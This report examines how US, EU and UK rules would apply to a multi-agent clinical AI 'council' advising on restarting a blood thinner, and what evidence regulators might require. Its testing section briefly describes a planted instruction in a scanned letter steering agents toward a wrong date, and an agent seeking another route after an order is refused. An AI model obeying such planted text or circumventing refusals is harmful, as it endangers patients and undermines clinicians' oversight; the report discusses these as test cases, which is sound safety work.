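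### Four conditions for exemption

The Cures Act also exempts some software that advises clinicians. The software has to meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's chart or a clinical guideline.
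3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The conditions are law. The FDA's interpretation of them isn't binding, but it tells a vendor which products the agency intends to pursue.

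The bleeding patient's council meets the first condition if its gastroenterology agent reads the endoscopist's written report, but not if it examines the endoscopy images. Similarly, the FDA treats a clinician's note that she has atrial fibrillation as medical information, but treats software that detects atrial fibrillation in a heart tracing as a device.

It is less clear whether software that reads repeated blood tests is a device. The FDA lists as exempt a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. But software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of blood tests over 24 hours is a device, because the FDA considers the series a "pattern". A council that reads the patient's daily blood count is probably exempt, but one that follows the count every few hours might not be.

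The third condition is a bigger obstacle. In the FDA's view, software that gives a specific treatment output or directive fails it, and "restart apixaban on day seven" looks like such a directive. A prioritised list of options meets the condition, and the FDA gives the example of a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation.

The 2026 guidance makes an exception for software when only one option is clinically appropriate. If the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The policy covers, for example, a program that suggests a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could later change its policy.

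The bleeding patient's case hardly fits this exception, because several restart dates are defensible. The vendor could instead have the council rank day seven, day fourteen and day three, with reasons for each. A ranked list might help the doctor consider alternatives, or it might just be the same recommendation with two unlikely dates added below it.

### Whether the doctor can check the basis

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, and how the developer built and tested the software. The software should also present relevant patient information with each recommendation and identify what is missing. The FDA doesn't think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation and automation bias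 grows when action is urgent. Advice on whether to reverse a drug's effect while the patient is still bleeding would fail for this reason, but advice on restarting the drug next week would not.

The FDA wants recommendations to rest on inputs that don't omit material information, such as the nurse's note about ibuprofen. An audit record that lists the documents no agent opened would help the council meet this condition.

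Explaining how the software arrived at its answer is harder. The FDA gives the example of a program that lists follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Although it involves no urgent decision, the program is still a device because its developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the details of the development and validation data, or the key variables behind each recommendation. A council's vendor may be unable to supply the data details or the key variables. It often buys the underlying model from a company that keeps the training data confidential, and an agent's written rationale can omit what determined its answer.

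The vendor could reply that the law refers to the basis of the recommendation, which a doctor can check against a guideline passage and a chart entry without knowing how a language model works. The FDA also accepts alternative approaches that allow an independent review. This argument is reasonable for a council that quotes its evidence and lists what it did not read, but weak for one that returns only a confidently worded paragraph. It is risky even for a council that shows its evidence, because the FDA wants a plain-language account of the method "regardless of the complexity of the software".

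The condition requires that the software be meant to make review possible, which doesn't guarantee that anyone performs the review. A hospital that allows 36 seconds per case defeats the purpose of the exemption, but none of the four conditions sets a minimum review time.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. According to the agency's page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no policy changes, sets no expectations for applications, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Comments were due by 19 October.

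Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the FDA's discussion paper leaves the existing policy on decision support unchanged. The paper creates no requirements for a vendor to meet or violate, but it is a useful sign of where the rules may be going. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA intends it to inform future guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, important guidance took several years to appear.

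The main idea of *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) is a grid with two axes. The first axis is how independently a function acts, in four steps: giving information without directing action, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

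*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, lists the FDA's examples of lower- and higher-risk uses. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is less risky than autonomously starting the orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke.

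Wording has little effect on a function's place on the grid. Hall Render reports that an output can direct action without words such as "recommend" or "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can start with general information and drift into instructions. The FDA asks whether functions used by patients, or by generalists instead of specialists, carry more risk because these users may be less able to notice a mistake.

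Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, a standard for managing medical device risks, which considers the probability and severity of harm. The grid's first axis measures how independently a council acts. More independence gives clinicians less chance to catch the council's errors, which lowers c in the earlier formula for uncaught errors, e × (1 − c). Neither axis measures the council's own error rate, e, which has to come from testing. The grid can also make weak supervision look safe. If a doctor signs every order but catches only a fifth of the mistakes, the council is closer to autonomous than its position on the grid suggests.

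### Six versions of the bleeding case

The table below roughly classifies versions of the bleeding patient's council. The FDA gives few examples, so these classifications are open to disagreement. The last column shows the likely result under the separate exemption for decision support.

| What the council does | Activity | Consequence of an error | Exempt as decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
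| Shows the doctor her risks of stroke and rebleeding, without a date | Non-directive information | Serious | Possibly |
| Recommends day seven to the doctor | Action-directing information | Severe | Doubtful, since other dates are reasonable |
| Queues an apixaban order for the doctor to sign | Supervised action | Severe | Unlikely |
| Places the apixaban order itself | Autonomous action | Severe | No |
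| Telephones the patient and tells her to restart on day seven | Action-directing information | Severe, and she can't easily check it | No, because it advises a patient |
| Orders a repeat blood count itself | Autonomous action | Limited | No, because it acts instead of advising |

The exemption does not always match the grid. An unnecessary blood count is among the least harmful mistakes the council could make, but the exemption does not cover this step because it applies only to advice to professionals. The FDA might not consider such a small step a device function at all. By contrast, the risk estimates in the first row could be exempt even though a badly wrong one might lead to a stroke.

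Covington also notes that the grid doesn't determine whether a function is a device, how much evidence each part requires, or how its parts correspond to Classes I to III. A vendor that lets its council queue orders as well as recommend them knows that the risk has gone up, but not whether it needs a different kind of regulatory application.

Utah's prescription pilot shows how a system can move along the first axis without a change to its software. The system acts under supervision in the first phase and would act autonomously on most renewals in the third.

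### The questions about agents

The FDA treats agentic systems as a separate topic. Hall Render reports that some, such as agents for care coordination or clinical documentation, may fall outside the FDA's authority. An agent that controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action could fall within it.

The FDA asks how autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the standard that agents that are medical devices must meet. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency also asks whether fewer opportunities for human review call for extra evaluation or oversight.

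Chains of actions are the most relevant of these to the case of the bleeding patient. A reviewer who approved each step separately might find nothing wrong with any step after intake. Requiring tests of whole chains would be more useful than requiring tests of each agent alone.

These questions mostly concern what a system does. A council that only gives advice can still mislead a doctor through false consensus, and a rule requiring human approval of irreversible actions wouldn't reveal that. Covington notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agentic systems.

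### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

The closest precedent for a medical agent is UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 under file number K253281. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the company behind UpDoc describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients.

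The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the app works. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for changing the dose. The clinician also sets the instructions for high or low readings that aren't emergencies. The patient reports readings by voice, text or a connected meter, and the app uses the clinician's rules to work out what the patient should do. Steptoe explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so the same readings and rules always give the same dose.

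The FDA found UpDoc substantially equivalent to an earlier insulin system called d-Nav. The clearance summary lists no clinical studies. The company submitted software documentation, including risk analysis and test results, along with studies showing that patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous mistakes. This may be enough evidence for a calculator that follows a doctor's rules, but it wouldn't show whether a language model can choose those rules well. The FDA also cleared a plan for future changes, all of which must leave the fixed dosing logic in place.

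It is unclear whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, and in September the government spokesperson told MedTech Dive the same. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI. One possible explanation is that the agency classifies UpDoc by its dosing calculation, which is not generative.

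The clearance doesn't cover people with type 1 diabetes, and it doesn't authorise the underlying model for any other product. Nor does it involve several agents debating a treatment. A version of UpDoc for the bleeding patient would start after her doctor had chosen day seven. The doctor might set conditions, such as no more black stools and no ibuprofen, and the software would ask the patient about each one before telling her to restart. It could well catch the ibuprofen. But UpDoc leaves the council's question, which day to choose, to the clinician.

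### Device classes in the European Union

European law has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a professional can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, in a French case under the previous law, that a program is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA lists alerts about drug interactions among its examples of exempt software, so the pharmacy agent could be a device in the EU but not in the US.

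Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

A wrong restart date could lead to a fatal stroke, so the wording of Rule 11 suggests Class III for the bleeding patient's council. Under European guidance, the class also depends on how much the decision relies on the software, which gives a manufacturer some room to argue for a lower one. A notified body must assess devices in all three classes.

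That requirement also brings in the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices and IVDs Confirmed as High-Risk*, an AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment. Industry groups wanted manufacturers to follow only the device rules, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction, but the final compromise left medical devices under both laws.

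The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that software used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts. The narrower definition could help the maker of a scanner with an AI scheduling feature, but not the maker of a council, because the council is itself the device.

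### What the AI Act requires of a council

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after sale. The Act lists what the logs must contain for remote biometric identification systems, but not for medical systems. It doesn't expressly require a council to store the agents' first votes or the documents that none of them opened, though a manufacturer could hardly investigate false consensus without them.

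Article 13 requires the instructions given to the hospital to describe the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, and to explain how to collect and interpret the logs.

Human oversight is the subject of Article 14. The manufacturer has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
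- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

None of this requires a doctor to approve every action in advance. A council that ordered blood counts by itself could comply if the ward doctor could cancel the orders, although national prescribing laws may still require the doctor's signature for apixaban.

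Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also make sure the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A manufacturer could cite this data duty to argue that the hospital shares responsibility for a medication list that omits ibuprofen.

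The hospital must keep the logs it controls for at least six months unless another law sets a different period, and Article 19 sets the same minimum for the manufacturer. Lawsuits can come years later, so a hospital that wants to defend its decisions needs to keep its logs longer.

### Which date applies

The Omnibus postponed these duties and created two deadlines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives them as they stand in the amended Article 113 of the AI Act:

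- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields that the Act lists, such as employment and education
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under product safety laws, which include the Medical Device Regulation

The second date applies to the bleeding patient's council. It was originally 2 August 2027, as Taylor Wessing notes. The postponement covers both the manufacturer's and the hospital's duties, so in December 2026 the AI Act doesn't yet require either to log the council's work or arrange human oversight of it. The Medical Device Regulation already applies in full. The AI Act's general duty to support staff in learning about AI, which the Omnibus made less strict, also applies already.

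A council that sorts patients in an emergency department could face the earlier date, December 2027, because the Act's list of stand-alone uses includes emergency triage. The European Union has clarified that a product that is both a medical device and on this list follows the assessment procedure for devices. The clarification does not cover the date, so the council's manufacturer would be wise to prepare for the earlier one.

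Manufacturers' duties under the AI Act may also shrink before 2028. The European Commission can now limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, but only by adopting a separate legal act. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal that would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Until one of these changes takes effect, manufacturers have to plan for both laws.

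If a manufacturer has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a product before the deadline, it can continue to supply the same type and model without meeting the new duties. A significant change to the design ends this exemption.

This rule suits an X-ray machine better than a council whose model may change several times a year. The manufacturer would have a reason to sell the council before August 2028 and then avoid major updates, even if a newer model made fewer mistakes. The manufacturer would also have to decide whether replacing the model is a significant design change. Replacing the model behind all five agents probably is, since it can alter every answer the council gives.

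### The United Kingdom and the WHO

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, which has no general equivalent. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older European rules. The 2002 regulations put much decision software in the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The MHRA has said it intends to move some of this software into higher classes. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme that works with companies to test how to regulate new AI devices. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulations.

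In England, the health service's safety standards add duties for both manufacturers and hospitals. Each must keep a hazard log and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to use. A qualified clinician must supervise both tasks. An obvious entry in the council's hazard log would be that the medication list omits drugs bought without a prescription.

The World Health Organization says in its 2021 guidance on AI in health that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. Its 2023 publication on regulation recommends documentation throughout a product's life, and its 2024 guidance on large generative models calls for independent audits, after release, of models used on a large scale.

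### Who can intervene and what the record must contain

| Regime | Who must be able to intervene | What the rules require on record |
|---|---|---|
| US, exempt decision support | A health care professional, who can review the basis and make her own decision | No device log |
| US, regulated device | Depends on the intended use; in UpDoc, the clinician sets and manages the plan | Adverse events and the manufacturer's quality records |
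| EU, AI Act from 2 August 2028 | Trained people with authority to override or stop the system | Automatic event logs, for at least six months |
| Great Britain | Depends on the intended purpose and, in England, the safety case | Serious incidents and, in England, a hazard log and safety case |
| WHO advice | Humans, who should keep control of medical decisions | Documentation throughout the product's life |

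The EU has the most explicit rules on both points, but they don't apply yet. If a council qualifies for the US exemption, its vendor doesn't have a device manufacturer's duty to report adverse events, even though the council's advice on apixaban could do as much harm as a regulated device's. The vendor has to let the doctor review the basis of the advice when it is given, but the device rules don't require anyone to preserve that basis for an auditor.

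None of these regimes specifically requires the full record an outsider would need to reconstruct a council's discussion, including each agent's first vote, the exact prompts and the documents left unread. A hospital that wants such a record in 2026 has to require it in its contract with the vendor.

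## The evidence regulators would need before use with patients

If a council counts as a medical device, its manufacturer has to show it is safe enough to use. The FDA's nearest precedent, the insulin app UpDoc, is of little help because a fixed algorithm calculates its doses. The FDA's non-binding discussion paper of August 2026 gives the most detailed outline of what a manufacturer might have to prove about a council.

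### Testing the finished product

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a "competency-based" approach that borrows from how medicine assesses doctors. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a sample of her knowledge and supervisors then watch her work. A device that accepts free text also faces more situations than anyone can test, so the FDA would first test it away from patients, which the agency calls benchmarking, and then under real or realistic conditions, which it calls clinical confirmation.

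The law firm WSGR says that the FDA wants to assess the final device as the manufacturer intends hospitals to use it. Results for the underlying language model are unlikely to be enough, because prompts, document retrieval, safety filters and the screen design can change how the device performs.

A council's finished product includes the intake software, every agent's instructions and the chair's rules for combining answers. The bleeding patient's council could run on a model that scores 95% on licensing exams and still miss the ibuprofen, because intake drops the nurse's note before any agent sees the case. A useful test would have to start from the whole chart. This takes more work than testing on exam questions, because someone has to assemble complete charts, including the routine documents that intake might wrongly leave out.

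Hall Render reports that manufacturers would set the scope of testing, the scoring rules, the graders and the pass marks in advance. Otherwise a company could look at its results and then choose a pass mark just below them.

Lenz objects that the FDA doesn't explain where the pass marks should come from. They normally come from a written statement of what the device must do, which is hard to write when its output varies. A requirement such as "recommends a safe restart date" is too vague to test, but "never recommends a restart while the blood count is still falling" and "names every drug in the chart that makes bleeding more likely" can both be tested.

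### Ten benchmark elements

Innolitics lists the ten elements that the FDA proposes for benchmarking. A manufacturer would use those that fit its product's intended use and risk. The last element applies only to agents.

| Group | Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | How quickly the device raises the alarm; false reassurance; needless escalation |
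| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual drift; refusing reasonable requests also counts as a failure |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, complete lists of diagnoses, settling on an answer too early |
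| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity for readers of different abilities, empathy, coercive wording, automation bias |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Performance across patient groups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
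| Agentic conduct | Agentic skills | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, stopping for a human before irreversible actions |

A safety test could change the bleeding patient's chart to show her blood count dropping again overnight. The council should then stop discussing dates and tell the ward that she may still be bleeding. Another version could hide an instruction in a scanned letter telling the agents to recommend day three. A council that refused to discuss blood thinners at all would also fail, because the doctor would get no help.

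Testers can easily check calculation, which is part of clinical proficiency, with cases at the boundaries of a rule. The US label for apixaban halves the usual dose in atrial fibrillation when a patient meets two of three conditions: she is at least 80, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) of at least 1.5 mg/dL. A 78-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg and has healthy kidneys meets one condition and should get the full dose. If the tester changes her age to 80, the dose should halve. If the tester gives her creatinine as 140 without a unit, the pharmacy agent should ask which unit the laboratory used, because 140 is plausible in micromoles per litre but far too high in mg/dL.

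To test whether the council's advice generalizes, the tester could move the medication list ahead of the endoscopy report, or rewrite the nurse's note in the patient's own words ("something from the supermarket for my knees"). Neither change alters the medical facts, so the advice shouldn't change. The tester could also compare the advice for patients who speak fluent English with the advice for patients who need an interpreter, whose notes may contain less detail about what they take at home.

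To test agentic conduct, a tester could have the dose calculator return another patient's kidney function. The pharmacy agent should notice that the name doesn't match and not pass the dose on. The tester would also want to see what an agent does after the software refuses an order. It may report the refusal, but it should not look for another way to place the order.

None of the ten elements directly concerns how agents deliberate, so a council whose members copied one another could satisfy all ten if their answers were usually right.

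### Contaminated and unrepresentative benchmarks

The FDA acknowledges problems with public benchmarks that Innolitics also raised in 2024. One is contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data. Suppose a model would answer 70% of unfamiliar questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It would score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%, and the extra nine points wouldn't help a patient whose case isn't in the training data.

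A test can also become saturated, meaning that nearly every model scores above 90% and the test can no longer separate a good model from a slightly better one. Several of the models in MedAgentAudit had already scored above 90% on licensing questions before they were put into councils.

An unrepresentative benchmark can mislead even if nobody has seen its questions before. The American College of Radiology (ACR) raised this concern before the FDA published its paper. In testimony to an FDA advisory committee, it asked for minimum standards for the diversity of training data and mandatory testing across diverse patient populations.

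Synthetic patients could fill some gaps, and WSGR notes that the FDA is asking how to account for the differences between synthetic and real data. For a council, the most important difference may be that invented charts are too tidy. A person or program that invents a patient also chooses her drugs, and will probably put them all on the medication list. The bleeding patient's problem exists because two parts of her chart conflict, so test writers would have to add such contradictions deliberately.

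Sequestered test sets, whose questions developers never see, are a reasonably good remedy for contamination. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold these sets and run parts of the assessment. Innolitics likes a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across products. But a common exam also gives every developer the same target to train for, so the third party would have to keep replacing the questions.

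### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA lists five ways to check a device under real or realistic conditions, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients.

In retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the device on old cases. The bleeding council could advise on 500 past patients whose doctors stopped a blood thinner because of a bleed. The testers would have to cut each chart off at the moment of the decision, because a later note such as "readmitted with stroke" reveals the outcome. Even then, the chart records only what happened after the restart date the doctor chose. If the doctor restarted the drug on day fourteen and the patient did well, nobody knows how the patient would have done if it had been restarted on day seven.

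Shadow deployment runs the council on live cases while hiding its output from the people giving care. It exposes problems that tests on cleaned-up old records can miss, such as a laboratory result that arrives an hour after the council has answered. A doctor might learn at the bedside that a patient takes ibuprofen, and a later comparison would show that the council had missed it. But hidden advice can't influence a doctor, so a shadow run can't measure automation bias. The hospital also needs a rule for when to reveal the output, in case the council detects a dangerous overdose that staff have missed.

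The third approach, used in Guardrailed AMIE's trial, relies on standardised patients, who are actors trained to present the same case to every participant. An actor playing the bleeding patient could mention her sore knees but disclose the ibuprofen only if asked what she takes for them. This council never talks to patients, so the test would have to include a doctor who sees the actor and then consults the council. It would show whether the council's advice prompts the doctor to ask that question.

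In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, with or without knowing where it came from. Blinding them would be worthwhile here, and testers could do it by mixing the council's recommendations with ones written by doctors in the same format, so that the clinicians can't favour either source. Like an auditor agent, the clinicians need the full chart as well as the intake summary.

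A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, follows patients from the decision onwards. Of the five, only this one can show how many strokes and bleeds occur after doctors act on a council's advice.

The FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study, and Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is asking how companies should choose and justify an approach. Covington notes that the agency does not say how much testing each level of risk requires. Shadow deployment and adjudication would probably be enough for a council that only summarises guidelines. The case for a prospective study is strong for a council that advises on when to restart a blood thinner, because bad advice can cause a stroke or a fatal bleed.

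### Compared with whom, and graded by whom

Many of the questions put to a council have no single right answer, so testers need another standard to compare its answers with. Innolitics quotes two of the FDA's options: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice".

The choice of comparator can decide whether a device passes. Suppose a panel considers 90% of a council's restart dates acceptable, along with 88% of those chosen by a typical hospital doctor and 96% of those chosen by a specialist in bleeding disorders. The council would pass if it had to match the median clinician, but fail if it had to match the specialist. A panel is the stricter and more stable standard, but its members can share a habit that later evidence shows to be wrong. The median clinician is a more realistic standard, but about half of all clinicians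 do at least as well.

WSGR describes another option, which is to compare the device with the care a patient would probably get without it. That care could be a doctor's unaided judgement, a delayed specialist review or nothing at all. On a Saturday, the alternative to the council's advice may be waiting until Monday in a small hospital with no weekend cardiologist, or seeing an on-site specialist in a teaching hospital. The same council could improve care in the first hospital and worsen it in the second, so an approval based on this comparison should state which kind of hospital it covers.

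Graders should be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA would expect the same of a language model that grades answers. For the bleeding council, this would rule out a grader from the developer of the agents' model, because it might miss the same errors they do.

Language-model graders are attractive because expert time is expensive. Innolitics suggests that a company could have people label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and use those to develop an automated judge, which experts would audit and a second model would check. Innolitics sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in recommending it, but the approach does reduce the cost of labeling.

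At an earlier advisory meeting, Dr Badano of the FDA compared three ways to evaluate generative AI. Benchmarks allow large comparisons but reward overfitting to particular data, experts are adaptable but costly and subjective, and automated graders need careful oversight to prevent leakage between models. In the eye study, for example, the two AI judges agreed only moderately about harm. The harm grade matters most for a council that advises on blood thinners, so clinicians should read every case that either judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

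### How many cases are enough

A test with no serious harm in it can sound more reassuring than it should. Suppose the true rate of serious harm is p and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n cases is

(1 − p)^n

A council that seriously harmed nobody in 300 cases could still seriously harm about one patient in 100. The usual convention is to rule out only those rates of serious harm that would produce no harmed patients less than 5% of the time. For 300 cases, the cut-off is the rate p at which (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which is 0.00994, or about 1%.

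To bring the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of serious harm down to 1 in 1,000, a test needs about 2,995 cases with no serious harm. This number comes from solving 0.999^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999. When no serious harm occurs, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. If one serious harm occurs, the test needs about 4,750 cases to reach the same limit.

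At 200 cases a day, a hospital could collect 3,000 in just over two weeks. But if only one of each day's 200 patients has recently bled on a blood thinner, collecting 3,000 such patients would take more than eight years, or about ten months for ten similar hospitals together. Regulators could also learn little about this group from a limit of 1 in 1,000 across all cases, because the group would make up only 15 of the first 3,000. With no harm in those 15 cases, the group's true rate of harm could be as high as 18%.

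The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious harm. If they recognise only half, 3,000 cases with no recognised harm support an upper limit of about 1 in 500 on the rate of serious harm. In a shadow deployment, nobody acts on the council's advice, so reviewers can count only recommendations that would probably have caused harm.

Showing that a council makes care safer requires even more patients. A randomised trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from 2% to 1%, and about 23,500 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%.

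The FDA concedes that some clinical confirmation studies may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and it asks how to set their size. Lenz expects sample size and statistics to be the main difficulty. A company could reasonably start with a few hundred cases to find common faults, as long as it doesn't present the results as proof that there are no rare faults.

### What a council would need beyond a single model

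The FDA has not proposed separate tests for councils. The five tests below are inferred from the studies of councils and of clinicians who use AI, and no regulator requires all five.

Regulators would first need a comparison between the council and its best single member, on the same cases and with the same information. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, both are right on 900, both are wrong on 35, only the council is right on 40, and only the single model is right on 25. The council's lead of 1.5 percentage points comes entirely from the 65 cases where only one of them was right. If the two were equally accurate, those cases would still split at least this unevenly about one time in twelve. The manufacturer would need more cases to show that the other agents improve accuracy. It should also report harmful answers separately, because a council can be more accurate than its best member and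 still be less safe.

A manufacturer should also measure the agents' discussion. The most useful figures would be how often a lone correct agent changes the council's answer and how often an agent switches its vote without citing new evidence. Final accuracy can hide problems with either on easy cases, where nearly every agent starts out right.

Testers should then make one member fail. They could give the pharmacy agent a false kidney result and check whether anyone notices, or switch the agent off and check whether the chair reports that the dose was not checked. They could also leave every agent working but give the nurse's note about ibuprofen only to the pharmacy agent. If the final recommendation mentions ibuprofen in 95 of 100 such cases, the council is sharing information well. If it does so in only 40, evidence that reaches a single member is usually lost, and adding specialists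 won't fix that.

Results by patient group need particular care in a council because each member may help some patients and not others, as the paediatrician agent did in the epilepsy study. For the bleeding council, the groups should include people over 80, people with kidney disease, people who need an interpreter and people with incomplete medication lists. A group that makes up 5% of a 3,000-case test has only 150 cases, and even if none of them involved serious harm, the true rate of serious harm in that group could still be 2%.

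Finally, regulators would need tests of the council and the clinician working together. WSGR notes that the FDA may measure the performance of the human-AI team, depending on the intended use. Clinicians often follow wrong advice and reject good advice, so a council's score alone can't predict what happens to patients. A good trial would randomly assign wards, rather than individual patients, to use a council, a single model or neither, because a doctor who uses the council for one patient may apply its advice to the next. It would count strokes and serious bleeds, measure the time clinicians spend, and give them the same few minutes per case that they will have in routine practice.

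### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening shows that a trial on this scale is possible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as in the ordinary service. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the screen.

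Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to ecancer (January 2026).

The trial is strong evidence because it compared two ways of running a screening service, so its results included the effects of any tendency among radiologists to ignore the software or rely on it too heavily. An ordinary accuracy test would have measured how well the software reads a stored set of images, but not how radiologists would use it.

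The researchers also tracked cancers that appeared between screenings, because some of these are tumours that the screening missed. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with 106,000 women. The trial gives good evidence that the new workflow finds more cancers and saves time, and weaker evidence that it prevents cancers from surfacing later.

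A clinical council would be harder to study than the screening software, which does one narrow task on one kind of image and can usually be checked by a biopsy that shows whether the woman has cancer. No test can show which day was best for restarting apixaban, but a trial could randomise hospitals, let doctors make the final decision in every group, and count strokes and bleeds over the following months.

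### Licensing an AI like a doctor

Some researchers would take the comparison with doctors further. Innolitics lists three articles that the FDA cites for its approach, including a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*. Lenz traces the FDA's model to medical training, licensing, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

A licence can cover many tasks and expand in stages. A council might start by drafting advice under supervision, then gain permission to order blood tests after a year of good results. An authority could also suspend the licence. Licensing therefore suits a general system better than a separate application for each of the many questions ward staff might ask.

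But an exam result is weaker evidence of a model's competence than of a person's. A doctor who can answer hard questions about bleeding ulcers will almost certainly notice when "acute" changes to "chronic" in a patient's history, but models that do well on exams sometimes miss it. Doctors who pass the same exam also make different mistakes, whereas a fault in a council installed at 100 hospitals can reach patients in all of them in the same week. Software would therefore need a harder licensing test than doctors do, along with limits on how quickly its use can spread.

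In *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, rejects the idea that software could hold a physician's licence. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* draws a line between AI as a tool that supports care and the practice of medicine. Physicians have a professional interest in where that line falls, though patients also benefit from knowing whether a person has taken responsibility for their treatment.

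The AMA's position is compatible with much of what the FDA proposes. The agency would use methods from medical exams to test devices, whereas state boards license physicians. The AMA has separately called for the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk, in a way that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

### Responses to the FDA's proposals

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, according to *GenAI*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

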